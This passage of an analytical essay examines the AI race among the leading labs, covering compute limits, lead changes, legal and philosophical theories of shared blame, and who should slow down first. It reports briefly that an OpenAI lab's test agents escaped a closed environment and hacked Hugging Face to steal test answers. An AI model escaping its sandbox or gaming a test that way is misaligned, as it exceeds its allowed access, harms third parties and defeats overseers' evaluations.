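| DeepSeek's R1, 20 January 2025 | OpenAI releases o3-mini, 31 January 2025 | 11 days | Altman's post, but OpenAI had already announced the model |
| Gemini 3, 18 November 2025 | OpenAI declares a code red, 1 December, and releases GPT-5.2, 11 December | 13 and 23 days | Altman's memo (Goldman) |
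| Claude Code update, late 2025 | OpenAI moves resources into Codex, by June 2026 | Up to about six months | Reporting on both companies (Reuters) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, 1 September 2026 | About five months | Dates only |
| Anthropic's stock market filing, 1 June 2026 | OpenAI files, 8 June 2026 | A week | Three anonymous sources on Altman's hurry (Reuters) |
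| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Anthropic sets a new record with Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | About ten weeks | Dates only |

Companies have responded to each other faster since GPT-4, but the fast responses are mostly announcements or releases of work that was already nearly finished. When a company had to change what its researchers were doing, as Anthropic did in late 2024, the response took months.

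### Whether chips and money set the pace

Perhaps no AI lab sets the pace, because all these companies depend on the same few suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months.

The surge in 2023 is the strongest evidence in these figures that one company was setting the pace for the others. It followed the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when companies that had hesitated to build large models suddenly wanted chips. But Nvidia had also just released a much better chip, the H100, and would have sold many of them anyway.

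Since then no release has had a comparable effect. Computing capacity kept growing at about the same rate as OpenAI introduced reasoning models, DeepSeek shook the stock market, and Google took the lead and lost it. Epoch saw some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. This steady growth suggests that companies are buying as much capacity as they can get, more than that they are following a leader.

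Other evidence points to a shared limit. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026 and still fall short of demand. Five companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use and rent from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. SpaceX, which owns xAI, even rents capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google.

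Money may become a limit too. In June, Epoch AI reported in *The finances of AI* that capital spending at five big technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. But Epoch AI judged in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) that financing was unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth.

A single lab's computing power can still grow faster than the total supply if the lab takes a larger share of it. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. If the total supply grows 2.5-fold in a year, a lab that grows fourfold increases its share by 60%. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably still goes to other uses, so the leading labs can keep increasing their shares for a while, but not indefinitely.

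The biggest spender is hard to identify. By Epoch's middle estimates, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. But the estimates for DeepMind ranged from about 1 million to 2.5 million, so it may well have been ahead of OpenAI.

Anthropic used to present its smaller spending as prudence. In December 2025 Amodei complained that some players were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, a remark quoted in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Anthropic has since spent much more. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimated that it spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year. By November, according to Parekh, Anthropic had committed $895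 billion to future computing and OpenAI $750 billion. Epoch attributed Anthropic's buying to customer demand, so Anthropic may not have been copying OpenAI, but its buying affects everyone else looking for chips in the same way whatever the motive.

Chips and money seem to limit how fast the field can grow, and competition explains why every lab tries to grow that fast. If a lab bought fewer chips out of caution, a competitor would probably buy the rest. Labs still affect the pace through their inventions, as OpenAI did with reasoning models. Astra may be another example, since Bogaart and colleagues noted that Fable 5.2 scored above the trend that held before Astra came out.

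### How often the lead has changed hands

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus, and that a model typically held it for about seven weeks. That count includes eight cases in which one OpenAI model replaced another. The lead passed from one company to another nine times between March 2023 and June 2026. If Astra regained it for OpenAI in September, as seems likely, Fable 5.2's record in November brought the total to at least eleven.

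Even nine is a little uncertain, because in another version of Epoch's data Fable 5 scores 0.29 points below the OpenAI model it supposedly overtook in June. That gap is far smaller than the margin of error.

The number of changes also makes the contest look more even than it was, as does Quartz's comparison of it to musical chairs. By Epoch's dates, OpenAI held the public record for about 86% of the days from GPT-4's release to Fable 5's, while Anthropic held it for about 10% and Google for 3%.

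If the company with the best public model sets the pace, OpenAI usually set the pace of the race it started until late 2025. Its case is weaker if the pace-setter is the company that makes rivals change their plans. OpenAI reacted to Google in December 2025, to Anthropic's coding tools around the same time, and apparently to Anthropic's stock market plans in 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each led and followed, and none of them can now say that it is only responding to the others.

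xAI has a better claim to be a follower in models. Grok 4 came within a point of the record in July 2025, but a year later Grok 4.5 scored about the same as Google's Gemini 3 had eight months earlier. In construction, xAI has led. Its Colossus 1 was among the first holders of a record for the largest AI data centre that has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic now uses it.

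Meta comes closest to being only a follower today. In July 2024 its free Llama 3.1 matched a two-month-old OpenAI model, which put pressure on companies that charged for theirs. Two years later its best model was seven or eight months behind. DeepSeek has never held the lead either, but it forced its American rivals to explain to investors why they needed so much money.

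## How responsibility divides between those who start a race and those who follow

People can agree about what each company did and still disagree about who is to blame, which is the third point dividing the four views. Those who blame OpenAI think it set off its rivals' hurry and should answer for it, while those who blame the other companies think each should answer for its own decisions, whoever went first.

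Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about who is responsible for harms with several causes. Most of their cases involve fires, poisonings and shootings, so their theories need some adapting to fit an AI race. The theories also apply only where there is a harm, so we will assume it was harmful for companies to develop AI faster and test it less than they otherwise would have. Someone who thinks the speed was good could use the same methods to divide the credit.

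### Whether a follower's choice breaks the chain

A fire needs oxygen, but people normally say that a short circuit or a dropped cigarette caused it. In their book *Causation in the Law*, the legal scholars H.L.A. Hart and Antony Honoré examined how people pick one cause from all the conditions an event needs. *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers, 2018) summarised their answer as two principles: people look for whatever was abnormal in the circumstances, and they give special weight to human choice. Hart and Honoré thought that if one person creates a situation and another makes a free, deliberate and informed decision to exploit it, that decision breaks the causal connection between the first person and any resulting harm.

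OpenAI could use this principle to defend itself. Nobody forced Nadella to challenge Google or Pichai to respond. Showing that both decisions were predictable would not help OpenAI's critics, because Hart and Honoré thought a free choice could break the causal connection even when the choice was natural and probable.

Courts apply the idea more narrowly. According to the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, a later actor breaks the chain of causation in Anglo-American law only if several conditions are met, including that the first party did not supply the later actor's motive and that the later actor is not a joint cause of the harm and does not act under threats or necessity.

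Google doesn't meet the condition about motive, because it declared its code red in response to ChatGPT's success. Its choice therefore doesn't break the connection between OpenAI and the result. Microsoft already had its own motive, but as OpenAI's main backer it looks more like a joint cause than an unconnected party that acted later. Anthropic and xAI meet the conditions better, because Amodei's reasons for building Claude and Musk's quarrel with OpenAI both predated ChatGPT. OpenAI can therefore disclaim responsibility for what those two companies did more easily than for what Google did.

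Other legal scholars have mostly rejected Hart and Honoré's theory. Jane Stapleton called judges' appeals to common sense "an empty slogan", and critics complained that Hart and Honoré had relied on their own intuitions about language. Summers replied that later psychology experiments support both principles, though the principles need refining. But he defended the theory only as an explanation of how judges reason, so people's habit of tracing causes back no further than the last free choice could still be a bad one.

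In the 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Honoré gave a reason for this habit of limiting responsibility. Without a limit, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to every parent, teacher and doctor who made it possible, and people would lose their sense of which achievements and failures were their own. This is a good reason to limit individuals' responsibility, but it is much less persuasive for a company with lawyers and a strategy department.

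### Harms with more than one sufficient cause

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. The test fails when each of several causes was enough to produce the harm alone. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, gave the standard example of two people who carelessly start separate fires. The fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone. The house would have burned even if one of the two people had not started a fire, so neither is a but-for cause.

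To fix this problem, the legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. Suppose three people lean on a car at the top of a mountain and push it over the edge, when any two of them would have been enough. None of the three was necessary to the outcome, but each was a necessary member of a sufficient pair, so all three are causes. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, distinguishes causation from legal responsibility and from who finally has to pay.

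If several companies' products were each enough to cause a race, each company could argue under the but-for test that it made no difference. Wright's test rules out that defense, but it covers only things that actually happened. It doesn't cover the chatbots that Google or Microsoft might have launched if ChatGPT had never appeared, because those were only possible replacements for a cause, unlike a second fire that actually burned.

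Another legal category for this is pre-emption. In an example from Honoré's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, someone gives a victim a lethal dose of poison, but a wound kills the victim before the poison takes effect. The wound is the cause of death, even though the victim was about to die anyway. By the same reasoning, OpenAI caused the public race even if another company would have started one within a year. But OpenAI can fairly say that it only brought the race forward, which matters when judging how much harm it did.

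### An invented example

People who accept that several companies caused the race may still want to know how much each contributed. Suppose that OpenAI alone would have sped up AI development by 4 months, OpenAI with Microsoft by 8, OpenAI with Google by 6, and all three together by 12. Suppose also that no group without OpenAI would have sped it up at all. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured these effects.

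A company's but-for contribution is the total minus what the others would have caused without it. That is 12 months for OpenAI (12 minus 0), 6 for Microsoft (12 minus 6) and 4 for Google (12 minus 8). These add up to 22 months, more than the total of 12, because more than one company could have prevented the same months.

Ferey and Dehez proposed the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, as a way to divide a harm without counting any of it twice. Each company's share is the number of months it adds when it joins the race, averaged over every possible order in which the companies could join one at a time.

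| Order of joining | OpenAI adds | Microsoft adds | Google adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Microsoft, Google | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Microsoft, OpenAI, Google | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Microsoft, Google, OpenAI | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Google, OpenAI, Microsoft | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7.67 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Let v(S) be the number of months that a group S would cause, s the number of companies in S, and n the total number of companies. Company i's Shapley value is the sum, over every group S that includes i, of [(s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)].

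The three shares add up to 12, apart from rounding. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with the following four properties, and Ferey and Dehez argued that all four suit the law. The shares cover the whole harm. A party that never adds to the harm pays nothing. Parties in the same position pay the same. If a harm has separate parts, dividing each part and adding up each party's shares gives the same result as dividing the whole.

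If either of two firms alone would have caused all 12 months, each has a but-for contribution of 0, like the people who started the fires. Whichever joins first adds 12 and the other adds 0, so each has a Shapley value of 6. The method's main attraction is that a company can no longer escape responsibility by pointing to another that was just as bad.

But the Shapley value doesn't depend on who went first. In four of the six orders, a follower arrives before OpenAI. OpenAI gets the largest share because the others could do nothing without it, not because it started. Using only the real order wouldn't help much, because it is unclear whether Google, with its code red, or Microsoft, with its older plan for a chatbot, came second. Google's share would be 2 months if it came second and 4 months if it came third.

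The result also depends on who counts as a separate party. If OpenAI and Microsoft count as one, their joint share falls from 10.33 months to 10 and Google's rises from 1.67 to 2, even though no one's actions have changed. In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) address a similar problem that arises when one polluting firm buys another's business. They first divide the harm among the separate actions, then add up each firm's shares.

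### Whether causation comes in degrees

This arithmetic assumes that one company can be more of a cause than another. Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, argued that people should be liable for a harm only to the degree that their wrongs contributed to it. Braham and van Hees tried to measure that degree. For each action, they counted the groups of actions that would have been enough to produce the outcome with that action but not without it. A party's share is its count divided by the total for all parties.

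Their method needs an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as "AI development sped up by at least six months". In the invented example, OpenAI is critical to three groups of companies that would have caused that speed-up, and Microsoft and Google are critical to one each, so the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. The Shapley value for the same outcome gives 67%, 17% and 17%. Changing how the harm is described affects the shares more than choosing between these methods. If the outcome is "at least a year", both methods give each company a third, because all three were needed. If it is "at least four months", OpenAI gets 100%.

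In *How much did each of the authors of this paper causally contribute* (2025), Beebee, Baron, Braddon-Mitchell and their co-authors doubted that there is any single thing to measure. They argued that other things that do come in degrees can explain everyday judgements about bigger and smaller causes.

Justice Everywhere's *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* uses a dish of black beans and cilantro to show why it is hard to say which cause contributed more. The dish has more beans than cilantro, but the cook could replace the beans and not the cilantro, so neither ingredient clearly contributes more overall. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT was a bit like the beans, since it had a huge effect but other companies could probably have started a race within a year. Google's decision to hurry may have been harder to replace, because hardly any other company had comparable research and as many users.

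The sceptics seem right that no formula can produce the true shares of responsibility. The calculations still help catch bad arguments, such as the claim that a company contributed nothing because the same thing would have happened without it.

### Parfit's two mistakes

A company's share of past harm is also a poor guide to what it should do next. The philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shows why with a case about a hundred trapped miners. Four people standing on a platform can raise the lift and save them all, and four are ready to do it. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people. If all five stand on the platform and split the credit equally, each gets credit for twenty lives, which looks better than ten. But the four would have saved the miners anyway, so the fifth person's help saves nobody, and the ten other people die.

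The Shapley value in this case is also twenty lives each, so the criticism applies to it too. In the invented example, if OpenAI and Microsoft are already racing, Google should consider the 4 months it would add, not the 1.67 months in its Shapley value. If OpenAI expects Microsoft and Google to follow, it should consider all 12 months. Parfit did not mind that such numbers add up to more than the total. He wrote that when four rescuers are all needed, each saves a hundred lives with the help of the others.

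Parfit thought it was also a mistake to consider only the effects of one's own act. If two people shoot a man at once and either shot alone would have killed him, neither person's act changes the outcome, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The people responsible in this way are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

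If no race could have happened without OpenAI, the smallest group is OpenAI alone, and a follower is responsible only for what it added. If Microsoft would have started a race anyway, the group includes both companies. OpenAI's claim that it was replaceable may make its act look less important, but it also strengthens the case against whoever would have replaced it.

Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported in March 2026 that Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, though critics thought its terms left the military a lot of room. Anthropic's refusal may have changed little by itself, but it could have changed a good deal if OpenAI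 had refused too.

Parfit's theory also leaves room for Anthropic's main defence. In another of his cases, a man has drunk poison and will soon die in pain. A second person can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that kills the poisoned man at once and painlessly. Parfit thought it would not be wrong to do this. Anthropic similarly argues that the race was happening anyway and that it could do some good by joining. This argument works only if joining makes the harm no worse. Claude 3 probably added to the pressure on OpenAI, so Anthropic needs the weaker argument that the good it does outweighs the speed it adds to the race.

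### Knowledge, intent, alternatives and benefit

Even a carefully calculated causal share leaves out most of what people mean by blame. Bernstein's *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* treats the step from causal share to blame as a puzzle. Braham and van Hees, who measured causation, warned that their numbers do not in general give anyone's degree of responsibility. They listed other factors that matter, including initiative, authority, gains and how voluntary the act was.

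In one of their examples, a junior officer orders soldiers to execute a prisoner, and a senior officer who could have overruled the order says nothing. Their method gives the two officers equal causal shares, but the senior officer is clearly more responsible. Something similar applies at Google, where a small group of leaders approved Bard after reviewers had advised against it.

The companies' responsibility depends mostly on what the people in charge knew about the dangers, what they were trying to do, what else they could reasonably have done, and what they gained or stood to gain.

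| Company | Knowledge | Intent | Alternatives | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rumour about a rival had just changed its own plans, but staff expected few users | To release before a rival, by anonymous accounts; to get feedback, by its own | Launch with GPT-4, or limit the preview to testers | A million users in five days, and soon a paid subscription |
| Microsoft | Employees had warned in writing about the chatbot since about May 2022 | Nadella said he wanted to make Google respond | Test for longer, since search was a sideline | A stake in OpenAI, but no gain in search share by that autumn |
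| Google | Testers complained about Bard, and two reviewers advised against release | To catch up with ChatGPT; Pichai said Google would be bold and responsible | Keep Bard with testers for longer | Little from Bard at first; much more from later models |
| Anthropic | Amodei had said in March 2022 that it shouldn't race ahead | To study safety on strong models, by its own account; it also told investors that the leaders might become uncatchable | Keep Claude for research, as it did for months, or work with weaker models | Probably lost the consumer lead, by Amodei's account; later raised billions |
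| xAI | Musk had signed a call for a pause | To build a safer AI, by Musk's account; he also had an old quarrel with OpenAI | Wait to see whether the call for a pause succeeded | Little from the first Grok; a very large data centre later |

Anthropic and xAI were founded by people who had warned about AI in general, while Microsoft and Google had received warnings about the particular products they were preparing to release. Ignoring a warning about a product seems worse, because a manager who hears that a chatbot gives dangerous advice can fix it. It is much less obvious what a founder should do about a general fear of AI.

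Microsoft comes out worst on intent, because the other companies at least claimed to have goals that did not require a rival to hurry. But Nadella probably did not want anyone to be careless. In the invented example, Microsoft's share of responsibility is about a third of OpenAI's, but someone judging by intent could easily give Microsoft the larger share.

OpenAI had the easiest alternative, since it only had to keep to its original plan. Google had the hardest choice because its main business was under threat, but that hardly justifies rushing Bard.

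A company that hoped to benefit and failed, as Microsoft did in search, is no less to blame for trying. Actual gains matter more for deciding who should pay to put things right, so the companies that have raised or earned the most since 2023 owe more now than they did then.

### Whether provocation excuses a follower

Blaming OpenAI need not leave less responsibility for the companies that followed it, though they often talk as if it does. Causal shares have to add up to the whole, but Braham and van Hees pointed out that shares of responsibility don't. Someone can be only part of the cause of a harm and still bear full responsibility for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that courts commonly hold each of several wrongdoers liable for all the damage they caused together. So Google's motive can be a reason to hold OpenAI responsible without excusing Google.

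Provocation usually excuses someone who lost control or had no decent alternative. Neither applies to a company that had weeks to think and whose own reviewers had given it one. OpenAI also probably did not provoke anybody in the relevant sense. Companies are supposed to release products that people like, and losing customers to a rival is not a wrong that entitles a business to lower its standards.

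Being provoked is not a good excuse, because OpenAI could use it too. Its executives hurried because of a rumour about Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI because they didn't trust it. Altman and Musk had in turn founded OpenAI because they feared Google. If each company could pass the blame to the one before, it would absurdly end up with Google for buying DeepMind in 2014.

Competitive pressure does make it reasonable to do some things faster. It justifies Google's hurry in merging its labs and perhaps in much of the code red, but not its release of Bard against its reviewers' advice. Microsoft can hardly use this defense, because it already had its plan for Bing.

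### Whether foreseeing the followers makes the starter worse

In Hart and Honoré's theory, someone else's free choice can break the causal chain between an act and a harm, even if the person who acted first foresaw that choice. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Honoré treats foreseeability as a moral limit on responsibility that has nothing to do with causation. He discussed a case in which someone wrongly blocks a path and forces a walker to go along a canal. If the walker falls in, the person who blocked the path is responsible, but if a passer-by deliberately pushes the walker in, most people would blame the passer-by.

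Many lawyers prefer to ask whether the harm was within the risk that made the first act wrong. Honoré thought this left the same difficulty, since someone still has to decide whether falling in and being pushed in are the same risk. If OpenAI was wrong to hurry, it was because hurry spreads, so a rival's hurried response falls fairly clearly within that risk. This is a good argument that foreseeing followers makes a starter's fault worse, even if it doesn't increase the starter's causal share.

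The argument only partly applies to ChatGPT, because OpenAI's leaders could have foreseen some hurry but not its full scale. It applies better to GPT-4, which OpenAI released after seeing ChatGPT's effects and even though its own forecasters thought a delay would reduce racing.

OpenAI deserves some credit for hiring the forecasters, and it would be perverse to treat a rival as more innocent because it never asked what might happen. It is fairer to judge companies by what a careful one would have foreseen. That was a good deal by February 2023, and this standard applies to every company that released a chatbot after then.

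Intention matters more than foresight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an old common-law maxim that no harm is too remote if someone intended it. Nadella was trying to make Google respond, so he did not need to guess whether it would. The claim about foresight that people usually make against OpenAI therefore counts at least as much against Microsoft.

Luck also affects who starts a race. Braham and van Hees described a voter who supports a harmful proposal that already has enough votes to pass. The vote contributes nothing, but the voter may still be to blame, because the vote would have been decisive if others had voted differently. Meta's BlenderBot started no race because few people cared about it. If it was careless to release an unreliable chatbot to everyone, Meta was careless too, and it avoided starting a race mostly by luck.

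### What an extra entrant adds to the risk

Critics of Anthropic and xAI say that each new competitor makes a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a simple mathematical model of this years before either company existed. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of ability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

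Two other quantities matter: enmity (e) and the range of ability among the teams (μ). Enmity is how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team draws its ability at random between 0 and μ. A team can gain a lot by cutting safety when μ is small, but skill mostly decides the winner when μ is large.

Armstrong and colleagues then calculated the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. If no team knows any team's ability, including its own, the chance of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. When e and μ are both 1, adding a third team raises the risk from 50% to 67%.

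The results change when teams know more. The table applies the model's formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5, meaning each values a rival's success half as much as its own.

| What teams know about ability | Two teams, μ = 1 | Three teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 4 | Three teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 63% | 5% | 3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 12% | 17% |

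An extra team usually makes a disaster more likely, but not when skill counts for a lot and each team knows only its own ability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are in the race.

AI companies in the real race know a lot about one another because they publish test scores and can try each other's products. Scaling laws also help them predict their own prospects better than anyone could in 2013. In the model, risk is always lowest when teams have neither kind of knowledge, so what the companies know makes the race riskier. But they hide their best unreleased systems, so they partly resemble teams that know only their own ability.

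When teams know everyone's ability, only the gap between the best team and the second best matters. The leader's safety is that gap divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety of 0.6 and a 40% chance of disaster. If a new team enters just behind the leader and cuts the lead to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. A new team that enters far behind does not change the chance of disaster.

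On this reasoning, xAI's first Grok added almost no risk, and Claude 3 added more because it eliminated OpenAI's lead. The reasoning also gives Anthropic some support, since a newcomer that took a commanding lead would make the race safer. But that safety would come from the size of the lead and would be the same for any company. Since Claude 3, no company has held a commanding lead for long.

The model is too crude to represent a company that is more careful than its rivals out of conviction, because every team has the same enmity and cares about safety only as much as winning allows. It also leaves out money, customers and when powerful AI arrives, so it can't show whether a new entrant speeds up development. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that groups should merge to reduce the danger. Google merged its two labs in 2023, but they already had the same owner, and the merger created a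 stronger rival for OpenAI. That probably narrowed the gap between the leading companies, which is the opposite of what a merger should do in the model.

### Tegmark's charge against all the companies

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies collectively. He told Axios that they had stalled any broad regulation of AI's potential harms for years. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he said. He argued that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He thought all the labs had given in to their incentives, and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked the most about safety.

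The philosopher Christopher Kutz's theory in his book *Complicity* might support a charge like this. According to *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018), the theory holds that people who intend to take part in what a group is doing are accountable for the group's wrong, however little they contribute to it. On this view, a getaway driver is accountable for a robbery even if the robbers turn out not to need him.

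The theory fits a race badly, because rivals are trying to defeat one another and have no joint plan to race. It works better inside a company, or for OpenAI and Microsoft, which launched Bing together on stage. Pauer-Studer proposed that people can also be complicit because their professional role depends on an organisation's principles. That could apply to a manager whose job was to get products through review quickly. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, argued for widening Kutz's principle, and a wide enough version might cover competitors. But companies that each resisted regulation for their own reasons would still have a weaker connection to one another than partners in a robbery.

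Tegmark's charge cannot explain how the public race began. Google changed course within three weeks of ChatGPT's release, and only a law already in force could have stopped that. The charge is more plausible for the period after the summer of 2023, when the companies were publicly discussing the dangers and lawmakers were listening. But lawmakers still made their own choices, and the companies sent them mixed messages. Anthropic, for example, combined warnings about AI with arguments for staying ahead of China. Testing the charge would require comparing what each company said in public with what its lobbyists asked for.

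Still, Tegmark has found a weakness in the followers' best excuse, which is that their rivals force them to move fast. A company that says it would slow down if its rivals did has especially strong reason to want a law that binds them all. When Anthropic narrowed its safety policy in early 2026, it still promised to delay dangerous models, but only if it believed it had a significant lead. That promise depends on what competitors do, and a law would remove much of that dependence. A company that offers this excuse while working against such a law can no longer blame its rivals for its speed.

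## Whether the companies in front owe the first move in slowing down

If every company promises to slow down once its rivals do, they can all keep the promise without ever slowing down. One of them has to go first, and the company that should go first may not be the one most to blame for the race.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young separated blame from this kind of duty in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). She wrote about harms such as sweatshop labour, which result from many people following the normal rules of business. She thought everyone who contributes to such harms shares a forward-looking responsibility to change the process that produces them, even if they did nothing blameworthy. How much each should do depends partly on their power over the process and how much they benefit from it. Her theory fits the AI race better than Kutz's theory of complicity does, because it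 doesn't require the companies to have a joint plan.

### Three grounds for going first

A company might owe the first move because it helped cause the race, because it gains the most from it, or because its restraint would do the most to slow everyone else. People give much the same reasons when they argue about which countries should cut carbon emissions first.

If the duty to slow down first depends on who caused the race, it falls mainly on OpenAI and partly on Microsoft and Google. But then OpenAI would still owe the first move even if it had fallen to fifth place, where hardly anyone would notice it slowing down.

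The company that gains most from the race changes over time. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had much more revenue than OpenAI, and in November it raised a record sum on the stock market. Nvidia has probably earned more from the race than either of them by selling the chips. How much a company has gained seems more useful for deciding who should pay for safety research than for deciding who should stop first.

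Restraint by the leading companies, which in late 2026 are OpenAI and Anthropic, would have the most effect. The company just behind the leader matters nearly as much, because a leader can slow down safely only if the runner-up doesn't use the chance to overtake. A believable promise to match a pause could be worth as much as the pause itself. The effect a company's restraint would have is the best ground for asking it to go first, since the point of going first is to get others to follow. Young also thought people usually have to meet this kind of responsibility by organising with others, so a serious offer to rivals could count as a first move.

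### The lesson of 2022

Anthropic has held back before. In 2022 it kept a finished chatbot from the public, partly for fear of starting a race, and rumours of the chatbot seem to have made Altman release ChatGPT sooner. None of the three grounds applied to Anthropic at the time, because it hadn't started the race, had no chatbot revenue, and was little known outside the field.

Anthropic's decision to wait doesn't show that restraint fails, because OpenAI could hardly reciprocate a decision it seems not to have known about. As far as anyone has reported, OpenAI's executives had heard only that Anthropic was building a chatbot, not that it meant to hold it back. To a competitor, a company that is holding back looks just like one that is about to launch. Amodei had apparently described the policy to Gwern that October, but Anthropic didn't explain it publicly until March 2023, six days before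 it launched Claude.

An announcement might have helped, since Altman would have had less reason to set a two-week deadline. But Anthropic would have had to reveal that it had a chatbot good enough to start a race, and that news might itself have set off a race. Altman also might not have believed the promise, and he was worried about Stability AI too, which Anthropic couldn't make promises for. The episode is good evidence against silent restraint by one company, but it is weak evidence about restraint that competitors can see and check, because nobody tried that in 2022.

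### Anthropic's new condition

Anthropic's original safety policy based release decisions only on how dangerous a model was. When the company rewrote the policy in early 2026, it promised to delay dangerous models only if it believed it had a significant lead over its competitors.

This condition makes sense because a company that is far ahead can delay and still be ahead, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a larger gap lets the leader be safer. But an AI model has typically held the lead for only about seven weeks. If every company adopted Anthropic's rule, most of the time no company would be far enough ahead to have a duty to delay.

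In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development worldwide, though it would support a pause only if well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop on the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. OpenAI argued that same week in June that no single company should decide the pace (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Both positions are reasonable, but neither yet required its company to act.

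### The July statement and OpenAI's first pause

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, while trying to steal the answers to the test. A week later, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir (2026) made that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

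According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, and said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone. They did not ask any company to slow down. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Executives could easily sign something that committed them to so little. Still, the signatories were asking for what Anthropic had lacked in 2022, a way for rivals to check that a company was holding back.

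OpenAI was the first big lab to announce that it had stopped any work. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached a critical level of hacking ability, and that it was pausing some work on the model, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's new safeguards to the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra.

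Fortune (2026) described the pause as OpenAI's first over safety, and noted that the company's own policy had committed it to pausing development at that level of risk. OpenAI was therefore keeping an earlier promise more than inviting its rivals to slow down. It deserves some credit for that, though it also said it was rewriting the policy.

Anthropic did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic argued its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. Less than four weeks later, Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument in August.

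OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The company warned at the launch that its models were becoming harder to understand and monitor, but this did not delay the release, according to *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (Bensinger and Seetharaman, 2026).

### The calls of September

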